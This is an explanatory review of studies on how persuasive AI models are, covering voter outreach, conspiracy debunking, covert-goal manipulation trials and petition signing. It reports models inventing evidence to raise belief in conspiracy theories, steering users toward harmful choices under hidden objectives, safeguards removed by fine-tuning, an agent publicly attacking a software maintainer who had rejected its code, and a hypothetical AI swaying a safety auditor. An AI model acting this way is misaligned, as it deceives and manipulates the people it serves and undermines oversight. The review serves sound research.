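| Chatbot, Meta users paid $1 | $2.64 | 5 points | $53 |
| Chatbot, Prolific users | $2.39 | 5 points | $48 |

The chatbot looks cheaper because of assumptions about what happens outside the survey. If an advertisement keeps a share r of its survey effect, its cost per persuaded voter is $0.05 ÷ (0.05 × r), or $1 ÷ r. At 1% this is $100, but 1% was the lowest guess among the 12 experts the team consulted. At their median guess of 14%, it is about $7. Advertisements become cheaper than the Prolific chatbot once they keep just over 2% of their survey effect.

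The team chose the lowest guess because field experiments usually find that campaigning has very small effects and experts tend to be overconfident. The same caution should apply to chatbots. If both methods kept 14% of their survey effect, the chatbot would cost between $340 and $530 per voter. The team acknowledges that its chatbot estimate may be too generous, since Prolific users engaged with the chatbot more readily than people who came from Meta.

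Reaching enough people is a bigger obstacle to using chatbots. Of 8,253 people who saw the Meta advertisement, only 73, or fewer than 1%, wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. If the same share of 130 million Americans responded, the chatbot would have about 1.1 million conversations and gain 57,000 votes. Prolific has only about 110,000 active American users, enough to gain 5,500 votes. A YouTube advertising campaign could reach 42 million people within a month and gain 21,000 votes, even if the advertisements kept just 1% of their effect.

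Voters may also dislike the idea of talking with a campaign's chatbot. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) asked people in the United States and Britain to imagine a human campaigner or a chatbot contacting them about an issue. They responded less favorably when the contact was meant to persuade them and when it came from AI. Hiding the persuasion inside an ordinary assistant would avoid the need for consent, but in the trial in Kalla's *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved support for a policy by 1 percentage point, compared with 21 for a single open conversation.

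### AI on the telephone

All of these conversations were in writing, but campaigns also telephone voters. The main evidence on persuasion by voice is an experiment that Ethan Busby and colleagues published in *PNAS*. They recruited about 4,300 American adults through the survey company Verasight in May and June 2025, according to Dolan (2026) in *Researchers used AI phone calls to test whether male voices are more politically persuasive*. Participants first answered three questions about spending on national defence and three about spending on aid to the poor. Then an AI telephoned them to discuss one of the two.

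In the calls described in *Эксперимент с ИИ-звонками* (2026), a report in the Russian newspaper Век, software turned the participant's speech into text, sent it to GPT-4o and read the answer aloud in one of 14 synthetic voices. Over two or three minutes, the AI asked for the participant's opinion and then gave several arguments for the opposite one. Participants knew beforehand that they would be dealing with an AI, but the caller did not identify itself as one.

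The calls moved attitudes towards the AI's side, more on defence than on aid to the poor. The experiment mainly tested whether men's voices are more persuasive than women's. Human speakers differ in what they argue as well as how they sound, but with AI the researchers could change the voice and keep the same instructions. Male and female voices were about equally persuasive overall. *The Sound of Persuasion*, the team's abstract, reports a penalty for female voices arguing for positions at odds with gender stereotypes, but this comes from an exploratory analysis of smaller groups.

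The experiment shows that AI can persuade people by voice, but not whether it does so better than a human caller, because no humans made calls. It also had no text version for comparison. A two-and-a-half-minute call fits about 375 spoken words from both sides combined, whereas the chatbot alone typically wrote over 600 in the experiments by Chen, Kalla and Le.

### Why beating an advertisement is not beating a person

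A 30- to 60-second advertisement has room for perhaps 75 to 150 spoken words. The chatbot in the August experiment therefore delivered at least four times as many, and participants had to read them and type replies. Someone can let a video play while thinking about something else, but a conversation stops if nobody answers. The chatbot could also respond to objections as people raised them, while the advertisement was the same for everyone.

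These differences may be large enough to explain AI's whole lead. On immigration, the models were 50% more persuasive than the advertisement (20.3 points against 13.5). When Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues used the same model for both formats, a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a static message, so the format made the difference. The comparison is rough, because a written message is not a video, and Argyle and colleagues found that interactive AI messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

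Human volunteers can also hold conversations, so if AI's advantage over advertising comes from the conversational format, it does not show that AI is more persuasive than people. An outside expert quoted by Smithsonian Magazine thought the effects in the voter experiments looked more like those of experts talking with people than those of ordinary campaigns. The contests against debaters and canvassers are much better evidence of an advantage over humans, because both sides used the same chat window.

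## Talking people out of conspiracy beliefs and into them

The voter experiments could not show whether AI persuades people more easily of true things than of false ones, because a preference between two candidates can't be fact-checked. Conspiracy theories offer a better test because most of them are false. Many psychologists thought that evidence could hardly change belief in them, because the belief met needs such as feeling in control or unusual. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected instead that believers had never heard good enough counterarguments. A committed believer often knows more about the theory than the sceptic, and different believers rely on different evidence, so a standard rebuttal misses most of it. A language model can respond to whatever evidence a person brings up.

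### Answering each believer's evidence

Each participant described a conspiracy theory they found credible and the evidence that had convinced them. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo condensed the theory into one sentence, and the participant rated their confidence in it from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers analysed only people who named an actual conspiracy theory and rated it 50 or higher.

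A randomly chosen 60% of participants discussed their theory with the model, and the rest had a control conversation about the American medical system, firefighters, or whether they preferred cats or dogs. For those discussing their theory, the model received their explanation as the opening message, along with their rating and an instruction to talk them out of the belief. Participants knew they were talking with an AI. After three rounds, which took 8.4 minutes on average, participants rated the same sentence again.

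The team ran the experiment twice, with 2,190 American believers in total. In the first run, the conversation lowered belief by 16.8 points more than the control conversation did (interval 13.8 to 19.7), and in the second by 12.3 points (10.1 to 14.7). The headline figure of about 20% expresses the same fall as a share of where people started. In the first run, belief fell by 21.4% in the treatment group and by 1.0% in the control group. Dividing the gap in points by the gap in percentages gives the approximate starting average:

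16.8 ÷ (0.214 − 0.010) ≈ 82

A fall of 21.4% takes the average believer from 82 to about 65, which still means thinking the theory more likely true than false. But 27.4% of the treatment group ended below the midpoint, compared with 2.4% of the control group. Even among people who called the theory extremely important to their worldview, belief fell by 5.8 points (0.3 to 11.4).

The effect extended to theories that nobody had discussed. In the first run, participants also rated 15 well-known conspiracy theories before and after the conversation. Average belief in these fell by 3.1 points in the treatment group and rose by 1.6 in the control group. Among theories that a participant had believed at the start (rated above 50), belief fell by 9.4 points in the treatment group and 3.3 in the control group. The control group's fall is regression to the mean. Some ratings above 50 were high by chance,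 and these tend to drop when people answer again. The conversation therefore accounts for about 6 of the 9.4 points.

A persuader this effective might also talk people out of true beliefs. About 1.2% of participants had named a theory that is unambiguously true, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's secret mind-control programme, and their belief did not fall significantly. But this group was so small that the confidence interval ran from a 39-point drop to a 52-point rise. A professional fact-checker rated 127 of 128 claims the model made in sample conversations as true and the other as misleading.

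### The correction of the 2024 results

In June 2026 *Science* attached an expression of concern to the article, a notice that warns readers while a journal looks into a problem. According to Phelan, in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the published analysis did not apply the screening rules as the article described them, and an error in merging code added stray rows to the public dataset.

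By then the team had rebuilt the analysis from the raw data and told *Science* that the new results matched the old ones in direction, significance and size. In September 2026 the team released a corrected archive, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, with 2,044 people in the main analysis instead of 2,190. The archive's abstract still reports a fall in belief of about 20% that lasted two months. The figures of 16.8 and 12.3 points come from the original analysis, so the corrected ones may differ a little.

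The main result stands, and other data support it. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan says in Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* that he and his students reproduced it in two independent experiments. *Short dialogues with AI reduce belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories* reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet substantially reduced such beliefs among 1,224 Americans who held them, and improved the views of those who had been unfavourable to Jews. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* tested theories that were only days old, after the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump, and found that a conversation with an AI worked better than a fact sheet.

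The results from the team's public website, DebunkBot, are harder to interpret. *Debunkbot Analysis* (Dollman, 2025) found that 61% of visitors who finished a conversation and shared their data were less certain of their theory afterwards, 23% equally certain and 17% more certain. The site has no control group, most visitors left before finishing, and those who stayed were mostly highly educated Democrats. The most common pair of ratings, given by 9% of them, was 100 before and 100 after. Some of these people may have been joking, and others may have been testing whether they could hold out against a bot.

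### Why the conversations worked

*Just the facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2025) tested eight versions of the conversation on 1,297 people to find out which part of it mattered. Belief still fell when the researchers told participants that the AI wanted to change their minds, asked them to debate it, kept its answers short, or had it offer facts without otherwise trying to persuade. The effect vanished only when the model had to persuade without counterevidence. Lin and colleagues saw a similar drop in persuasion when they barred facts from conversations with voters. In both studies, the ban may simply have made the model evasive.

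Who presents the evidence seems to matter less than the evidence itself. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, told some participants that they were talking with an AI and others that they were talking with an expert. Confidence in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points, with no significant difference between the labels. Of the people told they were talking with an expert, 21% wrote that they suspected an AI, but leaving them out did not change the result. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) make a stronger claim in a later article on health beliefs, *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, concluding that chatbots succeed "despite being perceived as AI".

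Counterevidence may not be the only way to weaken conspiracy beliefs. *Using an AI-powered "street epistemologist" chatbot and reflection tasks* describes a chatbot that asks believers to reflect on the uncertainties in their theory, and their conviction also weakened. But a persuader who wants to build up a belief needs evidence or arguments to support it, and could invent them.

### The same method in reverse

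*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rating their belief in it between 25 and 75. They then talked with a model randomly assigned to argue against the theory ("debunking") or for it ("bunking"). Starting from the middle left room for belief to rise or fall, and avoided comparing believers with sceptics, who differ in many other ways. The team left out a neutral control conversation because earlier trials had found almost no change in belief after one.

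The experiments differed mainly in the model and the prompt. One used a version of GPT-4o that the research organisation FAR.AI had trained to drop its safeguards, and another used the standard GPT-4o. In both, the prompt allowed the model to invent evidence. A third also used the standard GPT-4o but told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The last tested four newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and again allowed them to invent evidence. The table shows how far belief moved, in points, and the share of the bunking model's supporting claims that an automated fact-checker rated as false.

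| Model | Rise after bunking | Fall after debunking | False claims when bunking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o without safeguards | 13.6 | 12.1 | 27% |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 | 23% |
| GPT-4o with accuracy instruction | 4.6 | 11.0 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 41% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 89% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82% |

Both versions of GPT-4o that could lie raised belief in conspiracy theories about as much as they lowered it. OpenAI's safeguards made no visible difference, because the standard model argued for the conspiracy theory in 97% of conversations, as often as the version without safeguards. One participant thought it about as likely as not that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour, and their confidence rose from 49 to 99 after standard GPT-4o supplied made-up evidence.

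Models that made more false claims were not clearly more persuasive. Claude's claims were false half as often as Gemini's, yet Claude raised belief more. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but the GPT-4o experiments gave similar results. Even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, the two unconstrained versions raised belief by about 11 points.

People also liked the misleading model better. In the experiment with the safeguards removed, trust in AI rose by 0.52 on a seven-point scale after bunking and by 0.37 after debunking, a small but significant difference. Participants said the bunking model gave them more new information (6.2 against 5.1 out of 10), made stronger arguments and was more collaborative, perhaps partly because it agreed with something they half believed while the debunking model contradicted them. One sentence late in the paper reports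 the reverse for all four experiments combined, but it conflicts with the abstract and the results of the individual experiments and is probably an error.

### Accuracy rules and refusals

The instruction to be accurate cut the bunking effect from 11.9 points to 4.6 and left debunking about as strong as before. It worked in two ways. In about 15% of conversations the model did not argue for the theory, and often ended up arguing against it, so that belief fell by 14.4 points. In the rest it did argue for the theory, with 64% of the standard model's effect, or about 7.6 points. The two parts roughly reproduce the overall result:

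0.85 × 7.6 − 0.15 × 14.4 ≈ 4.3

If the model had always followed the instruction to bunk, the effect would still have dropped from 11.9 to about 7.6. More than half of the protection therefore came from weaker arguments, and the rest from conversations in which the model argued against the conspiracy theory instead.

The remaining 7.6 points show the limit of a rule about individual claims. A model can mislead with true statements by choosing suggestive ones and leaving out context, a practice called paltering, and a fact-checker who checks each claim separately will find few errors. The comparison is weaker because the team recruited participants for each experiment separately and did not preregister the one with the accuracy instruction. But the debunking effect did not change, so a different mix of participants is unlikely to explain the drop.

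GPT-5.2 behaved as if it already had such a rule. When the prompt told it to promote a conspiracy theory, it tried in 21% of conversations, refused outright in 16%, and argued against the theory in 63%. Belief fell by 14 points among the people it was supposed to convince. Only 3.6% of its claims in these conversations were false.

The models in these experiments increased participants' belief in conspiracy theories, almost all of them false, about as much as they reduced it, and participants rated the misleading model more highly. People's final beliefs depended mainly on the model's instructions and whether it would follow them. The protection that worked relied on the model's behaviour, so it is only as strong as someone's control over the model. FAR.AI removed GPT-4o's safeguards with further training, and Claude, Gemini and Grok lied readily with their makers' default safety settings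 in place. A misaligned AI could also ignore an instruction to be accurate.

### Whether truth has an advantage

A more hopeful reading of the same data is that truth has an advantage if large changes in belief matter most. With the safeguards removed, 16% of people in the debunking group moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% in the bunking group, even though the averages were equal. The newer models produced the same kind of gap. Perhaps this is because good evidence can settle a question, while invented evidence usually only makes a theory seem possible.

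The rating scale probably exaggerates this advantage. People started at 55 on average, so more of them had room for a 40-point fall than for a 40-point rise. Someone who starts at 65, for example, can fall 40 points but rise only 35. Even 7% could be enough for a persuader who needs a few firm converts and can have a five-minute conversation with enough people.

Corrections give the truth a clearer advantage. After the bunking conversations, participants read that the AI might have lied to them, then talked with a new copy of GPT-4o, which rebutted each false claim. In the experiment with the safeguards removed, belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. In the experiment with newer models, corrective conversations in both groups reversed the effect of bunking but not that of debunking. However, the correcting model had the full transcript and the persuader's instructions,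 and the correction came within minutes. Outside an experiment, someone misled in a private chat may never find out.

Debunking and bunking differed most in how they changed what people were willing to say in public. In the experiment with newer models, participants wrote an imaginary social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to post it. After debunking, the share who would post in favour of the theory fell by 24 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22. Bunking by Claude and Grok raised the share who would post in favour by only about 9 points each, and neither rise was statistically significant. Gemini's effect was smaller.

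Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they share than about what they privately believe, because spreading falsehoods can damage their reputation. They also see this difference as evidence that participants were not just trying to please the researchers, since that motive should have affected the posts as much as the ratings. This is reasonable but not conclusive, because a person may move a slider to be agreeable and still hesitate to publicly endorse a claim. That hesitation would be more of an obstacle for an AI that needed people to spread its message than for one that needed only one person's private trust.

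Conspiracy theories also differ from other false claims in how much people have heard about them. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave psychology students 30 reasoning questions, mostly about physics and probability, that people got wrong about half the time. Each student then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5, which argued for a right or wrong answer and was allowed to give false information. On the last question, which the team picked because the student felt unsure about it, the model persuaded students 82% of the time when it argued for a wrong answer and 76% when it argued for the right one. The difference was not statistically significant.

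Across two experiments, on the opening question, which students had answered with high confidence, the model changed 84% of minds when it was right and 57% when it was wrong. Knowing something about the subject therefore gives partial protection against being misled. In another experiment, the model tried to talk students out of correct answers in which they had 95% confidence on average, and it succeeded in 42% of conversations. When it only stated its answer without discussion, it succeeded 17% of the time.

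Students learned to distrust a model that gave bad advice only if somebody told them the right answers. With this feedback, a model that had been wrong four times in a row persuaded 61% of them on the last question, compared with 95% for a model that had been right four times. Without feedback, the figures were 89% and 90%. Quiz takers in the study by Liu and colleagues became warier after recognizing bad advice, but these students mostly failed to recognize it from the conversation alone. People seldom get such feedback on claims about secret plots, which are by nature hard to check.

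General distrust of AI offers some protection against false arguments, but it also makes people harder to persuade of the truth. When Costello and colleagues pooled their four experiments, people who trusted AI more shifted their beliefs further in whichever direction the model argued, while frequent users shifted theirs less. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026) found that a model persuades less well when people see it as politically biased. Its main measure was agreement with misconceptions, so the suspicion that might have protected people from a dishonest model also made them harder to correct.

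## Persuaders with a hidden aim

In most persuasion trials, people can tell that the persuader is arguing for one side. Even the quiz takers whom Claude misled knew that its advice might be bad. A misaligned AI would have good reason to hide its aim and pose as a neutral assistant. Two teams have tested how well this works in a single conversation by giving a model a goal that participants could not see.

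### Bad advice from a friendly assistant

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 233 people asked GPT-4o for advice about imaginary situations. Some chose a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medication and an online clothes shop. Others decided how to handle low self-esteem, a conflict with a close friend and criticism at work. Each situation had one good option and three harmful ones. For purchases, the harmful options were a product that might not exist, one that was over budget, and one with a low initial price but recurring fees. For personal problems, they were avoiding the issue, venting without trying to solve it, and blaming oneself. Participants rated all four options, talked with the model for at least ten turns, and rated the options again.

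The team randomly assigned each participant to one of three versions of the model. The neutral version had instructions to serve the participant's interests. The manipulative version had instructions to steer the participant towards a particular harmful option, with 100 points for success, 50 for any other harmful option and none for the good one. The third version had the same instructions as the manipulative one, plus a list of manipulation techniques from psychological research, such as guilt-tripping and false urgency. All three versions received the participant's scores on a short personality test.

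| Share of decisions | Neutral | Manipulative | Manipulative with list of techniques |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Purchases: shifted to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Purchases: shifted to the good option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Personal problems: shifted to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Personal problems: shifted to the good option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

The abstract gives slightly different figures for harmful shifts in purchases (35.8% for the neutral version and 62.3% for the manipulative one), but the pattern is the same. The neutral model moved many people to the good option, so the gap between the versions combines the damage done by bad advice with the loss of good advice. The trial cannot separate these effects because it had no group without advice.

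The list of techniques did not make the model more harmful. The team concludes that a hidden objective alone is enough to sway people. That goes too far, because the manipulative version without the list was still told to consider the person's emotions and vulnerabilities before choosing a strategy. The trial did not include a model with only a hidden objective.

With the list, the model's most common technique was pleasantness ("pleasure induction"), which it used in 45.8% of its replies about personal problems and 29.8% of those about purchases. It used false urgency in only 3.0% of replies about purchases and made up information in 3.9%.

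Participants were also choosing for an imaginary shopper, at no cost to themselves. The products had no brand names, so participants had little to judge them by except the descriptions and the assistant. Someone spending their own money might check more carefully.

### Counting manipulative techniques

Akbulut and colleagues tested whether more manipulation does more harm by counting the manipulative techniques Gemini 3 Pro used and comparing outcomes among 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants considered a public policy, divided an imaginary sum between two invented investment funds, or chose between two invented health supplements. In both AI conditions, the model had a covert goal of winning support for one option. The researchers instructed it to use particular manipulative techniques in one condition, and not to deceive people or invent information in the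 other. The comparison group read cards that favoured one side.

The table gives the share of people who switched to the side that the AI or the cards supported, among those who initially leaned away from it. The shares are calculated from the team's published counts and odds ratios.

| Topic | Cards | AI with a covert goal | AI also told to manipulate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
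| Investments | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Supplements | 46% | 41% | 55% |

Another language model checked the policy conversations for eight techniques, including appeals to fear or guilt, false urgency and making people doubt their own perception. At least one appeared in 30.3% of Gemini's replies when the prompt asked for manipulation and in 8.8% when it did not. Switching was only 3 points higher with the manipulation prompt, which was not a significant difference. With about 500 people in each group, the 95% interval for that difference runs from roughly −3 to 9 points, so manipulation may still have helped a little.

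The instruction to manipulate mattered more for supplements, where it raised switching by 14 points over the covert goal alone. But the team counted manipulation techniques only in the policy conversations, so the trial does not show whether manipulation caused the increase. The team suspects that Gemini's safeguards on health topics made it dull to talk to. Participants rated its knowledge at 2.8 out of 5 without the instruction and 3.3 with it, so the instruction may have increased switching just by making the model livelier.

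People were less likely to move towards the AI's side in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to in those where it disparaged an outside group or cast doubt on institutions and the media. The team did not assign these techniques at random, so the model may have appealed to guilt when someone was already resisting.

The counts are uncertain. The model that did the counting was 95% accurate on clear examples that experts had labelled, but it matched human raters on only 57% of a set of hard cases. Domain experts who reviewed a small sample agreed with it only slightly more often than they would have by chance.

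Neither trial measured serious harm. In the Gemini trial, each invented fund and supplement had advantages and drawbacks, so a switch shows influence but not necessarily a bad choice. Sabour and colleagues included clearly worse options, but participants had nothing at stake. Results for participants in India differed significantly from those for participants in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons.

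Despite these limits, developers already use such trials in safety testing. Google DeepMind (2026) describes its method as the basis for testing its models for harmful manipulation. The company has also added an exploratory threshold to its safety framework for models that people could misuse to systematically change beliefs and behaviour, possibly causing severe harm.

### What people notice

Few people in the trial by Sabour and colleagues seemed to realize that the assistant was working against them. Between 76% and 87% called the manipulative versions helpful, compared with 87% to 98% for the neutral one. In comments on purchases, 13.2% of people who had talked with the manipulative version mentioned signs of a hidden motive, as did 28.9% of those whose model also had the list of techniques. The list therefore seems to have made users more suspicious without making the model more harmful,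 though each group had only about 40 people. For personal problems, fewer than 10% mentioned a hidden motive. More people may have had doubts, since the team did not ask about motives directly.

False statements are also hard to notice. In the contests between AI and expert humans, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues asked persuadees whether their partner had "lied or made things up". The correlation between their answers and the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate was just 0.05, so that share accounted for about 0.25% of the variation in the answers. Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with the feeling of having learned a lot, and about as strongly associated with persuasion.

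The correlation may be weak partly because the automated fact-checker made errors. The models also had no instruction to lie, and many of their false claims were probably plausible mistakes about policy details, which are harder to spot than a lie about something the listener knows. Knowing the subject gave some protection in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, so an expert would probably catch more errors than these volunteers did, particularly with time to look things up. For ordinary audiences, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues conclude that accuracy will depend more on the people who build and deploy the models than on listeners.

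### Persuading without a plan

Someone who wants a favour from a wary person usually has to find out what that person knows and wants, then decide what to reveal and what to withhold. Psychologists call the ability to understand other people's beliefs and desires theory of mind. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model could use this ability to plan how to change someone's choice.

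The game has a persuader and a target, who must choose one of three policy proposals. Each proposal affects three things, such as the safety of AI models, the speed of their development and public trust in them, so there are nine facts. The persuader knows all nine and wants the target to choose, for example, proposal A. The target lacks four of the facts and initially prefers C. It would choose A if it learned two particular facts but B if it learned all of them, so a persuader who reveals nothing or everything fails.

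In some games, the persuader could see what the target knew and valued, while in the others it had to ask. The team compared human persuaders with o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from April 2025, in three experiments. In the first, the target was a program that always chose the best proposal given its values and information. It answered questions truthfully but gave no information unless asked. In the second, people played the target using values the researchers assigned them, and in the third, they used their own. The table shows how often the persuader succeeded.

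| Target | o3, had to ask | Humans, had to ask | o3, saw target's mind | Humans, saw target's mind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Program | 6% | 29% | 65% | 22% |
| Person with assigned values | 51% | 34% | 66% | 35% |
| Person with own values | 43% | 37% | 94% | 54% |

When o3 had to find out the program's information and preferences, it did no better than chance, which the team set at 10%. On average, humans asked 6.1 questions and revealed 2.5 facts per game, while o3 asked 4.7 questions and revealed 5.3 facts. Revealing extra facts could ruin the persuader's chances by making B more attractive to the program.

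With human targets, o3 succeeded in about half of the games where it had to ask questions, although it asked only 0.4 per game in the second experiment. The team calculated that the programmed target would have been persuaded by the same messages only 2% of the time. People were easier to persuade partly because they volunteered what they cared about. When two proposals looked equally good, the programmed target always kept its original choice, whereas people may have gone along with the persuader. In some games, proposal A was also better for the target than its first choice, so the persuader could win without harming the target.

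The team concludes that o3 can persuade people without planning around their beliefs and desires. However, the experiments with people are small, and o3's lead over humans was significant only when the persuader could see the target's beliefs and desires. The team discarded 182 of 413 games in the second experiment and 224 of 422 in the third because the targets' first choices did not fit their values. The 94% figure comes from 18 games. The team also acknowledges that o3 may have failed against the program for other reasons, such as difficulty keeping track of information or a mismatch with an unusually uncooperative partner.

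Strategic manipulation can require a persuader to conceal one fact while revealing another. An AI trying to get a safety auditor to approve something dangerous could not rely on sending a long list of facts, because some might lead the auditor to refuse. Success in open debates is therefore weak evidence that a model could manage such a task. But o3 mainly had trouble discovering what the target knew and wanted. When it already had this information, it succeeded against the program 65% of the time, about three times as often as the humans. An assistant with access to someone's emails might start with much of the information it needed, and models newer than o3 may be better at finding out the rest.

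### Capacity and inclination

In all these trials, the researchers chose the aim and told the model to pursue it. The results therefore show what a model can do on request, but not whether it would choose to manipulate people. Akbulut and colleagues came closer to measuring that inclination in simulated policy conversations. Manipulative techniques appeared in 64.5% of replies when the prompt asked for them, 22.3% when the model had only a covert goal, and 1.9% when its task was to help the user decide. Most of the manipulation thus depended on the goal the researchers supplied.

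Models use persuasive techniques without being told to. Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026), in *Spontaneous Persuasion*, simulated conversations in which users asked five models for information or advice, and found at least one such technique in 7,654 of 7,657 replies. But the list of techniques was very broad. It included encouragement, as well as logical arguments, which appeared in 69% of replies. Because the users were simulated, the study could not show whether the replies would change anyone's mind. It shows that models often try to make advice convincing, which is different from pursuing a secret aim.

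*Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models refuse requests to persuade people of harmful things. On clearly harmful topics such as physical violence, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never tried to persuade, while Gemini 3 Pro tried in about 90% of cases on a low reasoning setting and about 25% on a high one. But on conspiracy theories and undermining human control, GPT-5.1 and Claude refused only 15% to 20% of the time. These figures measure obedience, and a model could comply without wanting to manipulate anyone, or refuse while having a harmful aim of its own.

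Most direct evidence that AI models are inclined to persuade people in pursuit of a hidden aim comes from simulations. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) searched for fictional workplace scenarios in which models misbehave. In some, a model pursued its own motives against instructions, including by steering a human coworker. The study had no human participants, and because the search was designed to find failures, it does not show how common they are in ordinary use. The team also cites a real incident in which an autonomous agent published a personal attack on a volunteer who helped maintain a software library, to pressure him into changing his mind after he rejected its code.

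That was an open attack by a single agent, not a long deception. No trial with human participants has tested a model that chooses on its own to manipulate people over weeks for its own ends. Kalla's eight-week trial used hidden persuasion, but the researchers decided what the chatbot would argue for. A test of whether a model chooses to manipulate people would be hard to design, because telling it to do so would remove the choice under study. Lynch and colleagues also warn that a model may behave differently if it recognizes that it is in a test.

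## From changed opinions to signatures and donations

In most of the trials so far, people responded to an AI by moving a slider or choosing on behalf of an imaginary shopper. Neither response commits them to anything, and they may still be unwilling to act on it. Two research teams have asked people to sign a real petition or give away real money at the end of the conversation.

### What counted as an action

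For *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues collected 17,950 responses from 14,779 British adults in two experiments, in September 2025 and March 2026. They randomly assigned each participant one of eight real petitions. For example, Compassion in World Farming wanted to end the suffering of mother pigs, and the Electoral Reform Society wanted seats in parliament to match how people vote. Participants rated their support for the petition and its sponsor, talked with a model for about seven minutes, and rated both again. The researchers instructed the model to get the person to sign without revealing that it was trying to persuade them. Control conversations covered topics such as recycling.

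Everyone then had the chance to sign the petition by opening a separate page, entering their name and email address, agreeing to receive emails from the organisation, and pressing a button. The researchers counted only people who completed every step.

The September experiment also offered three ways to help with money. Participants could give the sponsoring organisation any part of a bonus of between £0.50 and £4. They could click a button up to 100 times, earning the organisation 3p per click. Finally, they could move the money to GiveWell, an independent charity evaluator, or leave it where it was. In March, participants directed 25p to the organisation, to GiveWell, or to neither. The table shows the effects compared with the control group.

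| Action | September 2025 | March 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Signing the petition | +12.8 percentage points | +19.7 percentage points |
| Choosing the sponsor over another charity | +11.3 percentage points | +6.1 percentage points |
| Giving away part of the bonus | +£0.08 per person | not tested |
| Clicking to raise money | +2.3 clicks per person | not tested |

The conversations therefore produced about 13 extra signatures per hundred people in the first experiment and 20 in the second. The effects on money and effort were much smaller. The 2.3 extra clicks were worth about 7p at 3p each, and the effect on clicks was no longer significant when the researchers left out a petition on child poverty. The extra donation rose to 12p among people with a larger bonus of £2 or £4.

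Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues also reviewed earlier randomized experiments on petition signing. The effects in their own experiments were at least as large as most of those, including some from face-to-face canvassing, and often larger. But the earlier studies varied widely in their methods and results.

Some of the effect on signing may come from the request rather than the arguments. The AI spent seven minutes on a single petition and asked for a signature, while the control group talked about something else before seeing the same offer to sign. A third group, in which the AI only mentioned the petition and asked people to sign, would have separated the two effects.

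The reason for the second experiment's larger effect is also unclear. That experiment tested new strategies, newer models and two new petitions on prominent issues. The new strategies cannot fully explain the difference, because the same prompt to supply facts about the issue raised signing by 12 points in the first experiment and 16 in the second.

### Why the best persuaders did not get the most signatures

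That prompt had changed opinions the most in earlier research, and it did so again. In September, it raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for prompts drawn at random from a pool of 200. But the random prompts did just as well at getting signatures, with an effect of 13 points compared with 12 for that prompt.

The March experiment compared eight strategies. One asked the model to help people form a concrete plan for when and how they would act. Another led them through a series of growing commitments, from shared values to an explicit pledge. Three others appealed to emotion, to anticipated regret, or to people's image of themselves as acting on their values. Two gave information, one about the issue and one about what a single action can achieve. The last let the model combine any of these.

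The combined strategy raised signing the most, by 23.7 points, followed by planning (21.2) and growing commitments (20.6). Facts about the issue changed attitudes the most but raised signing the least, by 16.2 points. Every strategy had a large effect on signing, while effects on support for the petition ranged from almost zero (0.02 standard deviations) to 0.25 standard deviations.

The researchers then tested whether the versions of the AI that changed attitudes most also got the most signatures. In September, across 15 versions made from five models and three kinds of prompt, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05. In March, across the eight strategies, it was 0.18. Neither correlation differed significantly from zero.

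Correlations based on so few points are very imprecise. Statisticians usually calculate their confidence intervals by transforming the correlation r into a quantity z that is roughly normally distributed:

z = ½ ln((1 + r) ÷ (1 − r)), with standard error 1 ÷ √(n − 3)

Here n is the number of points. With 15 versions, the 95% interval around 0.05 runs from −0.47 to 0.55. With eight strategies, the interval around 0.18 runs from −0.60 to 0.79. The September result makes a very strong relationship unlikely, but both experiments are compatible with a moderate one.

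Each version in the September experiment had only about 430 participants, so chance alone would shift its signing rate by about 2 percentage points. If the versions truly differed by little more than that, the researchers could not have ranked them reliably and could have missed a real correlation. The paper's statement that it found "no evidence" of a correlation is therefore better supported than its heading, which calls the two effects uncorrelated.

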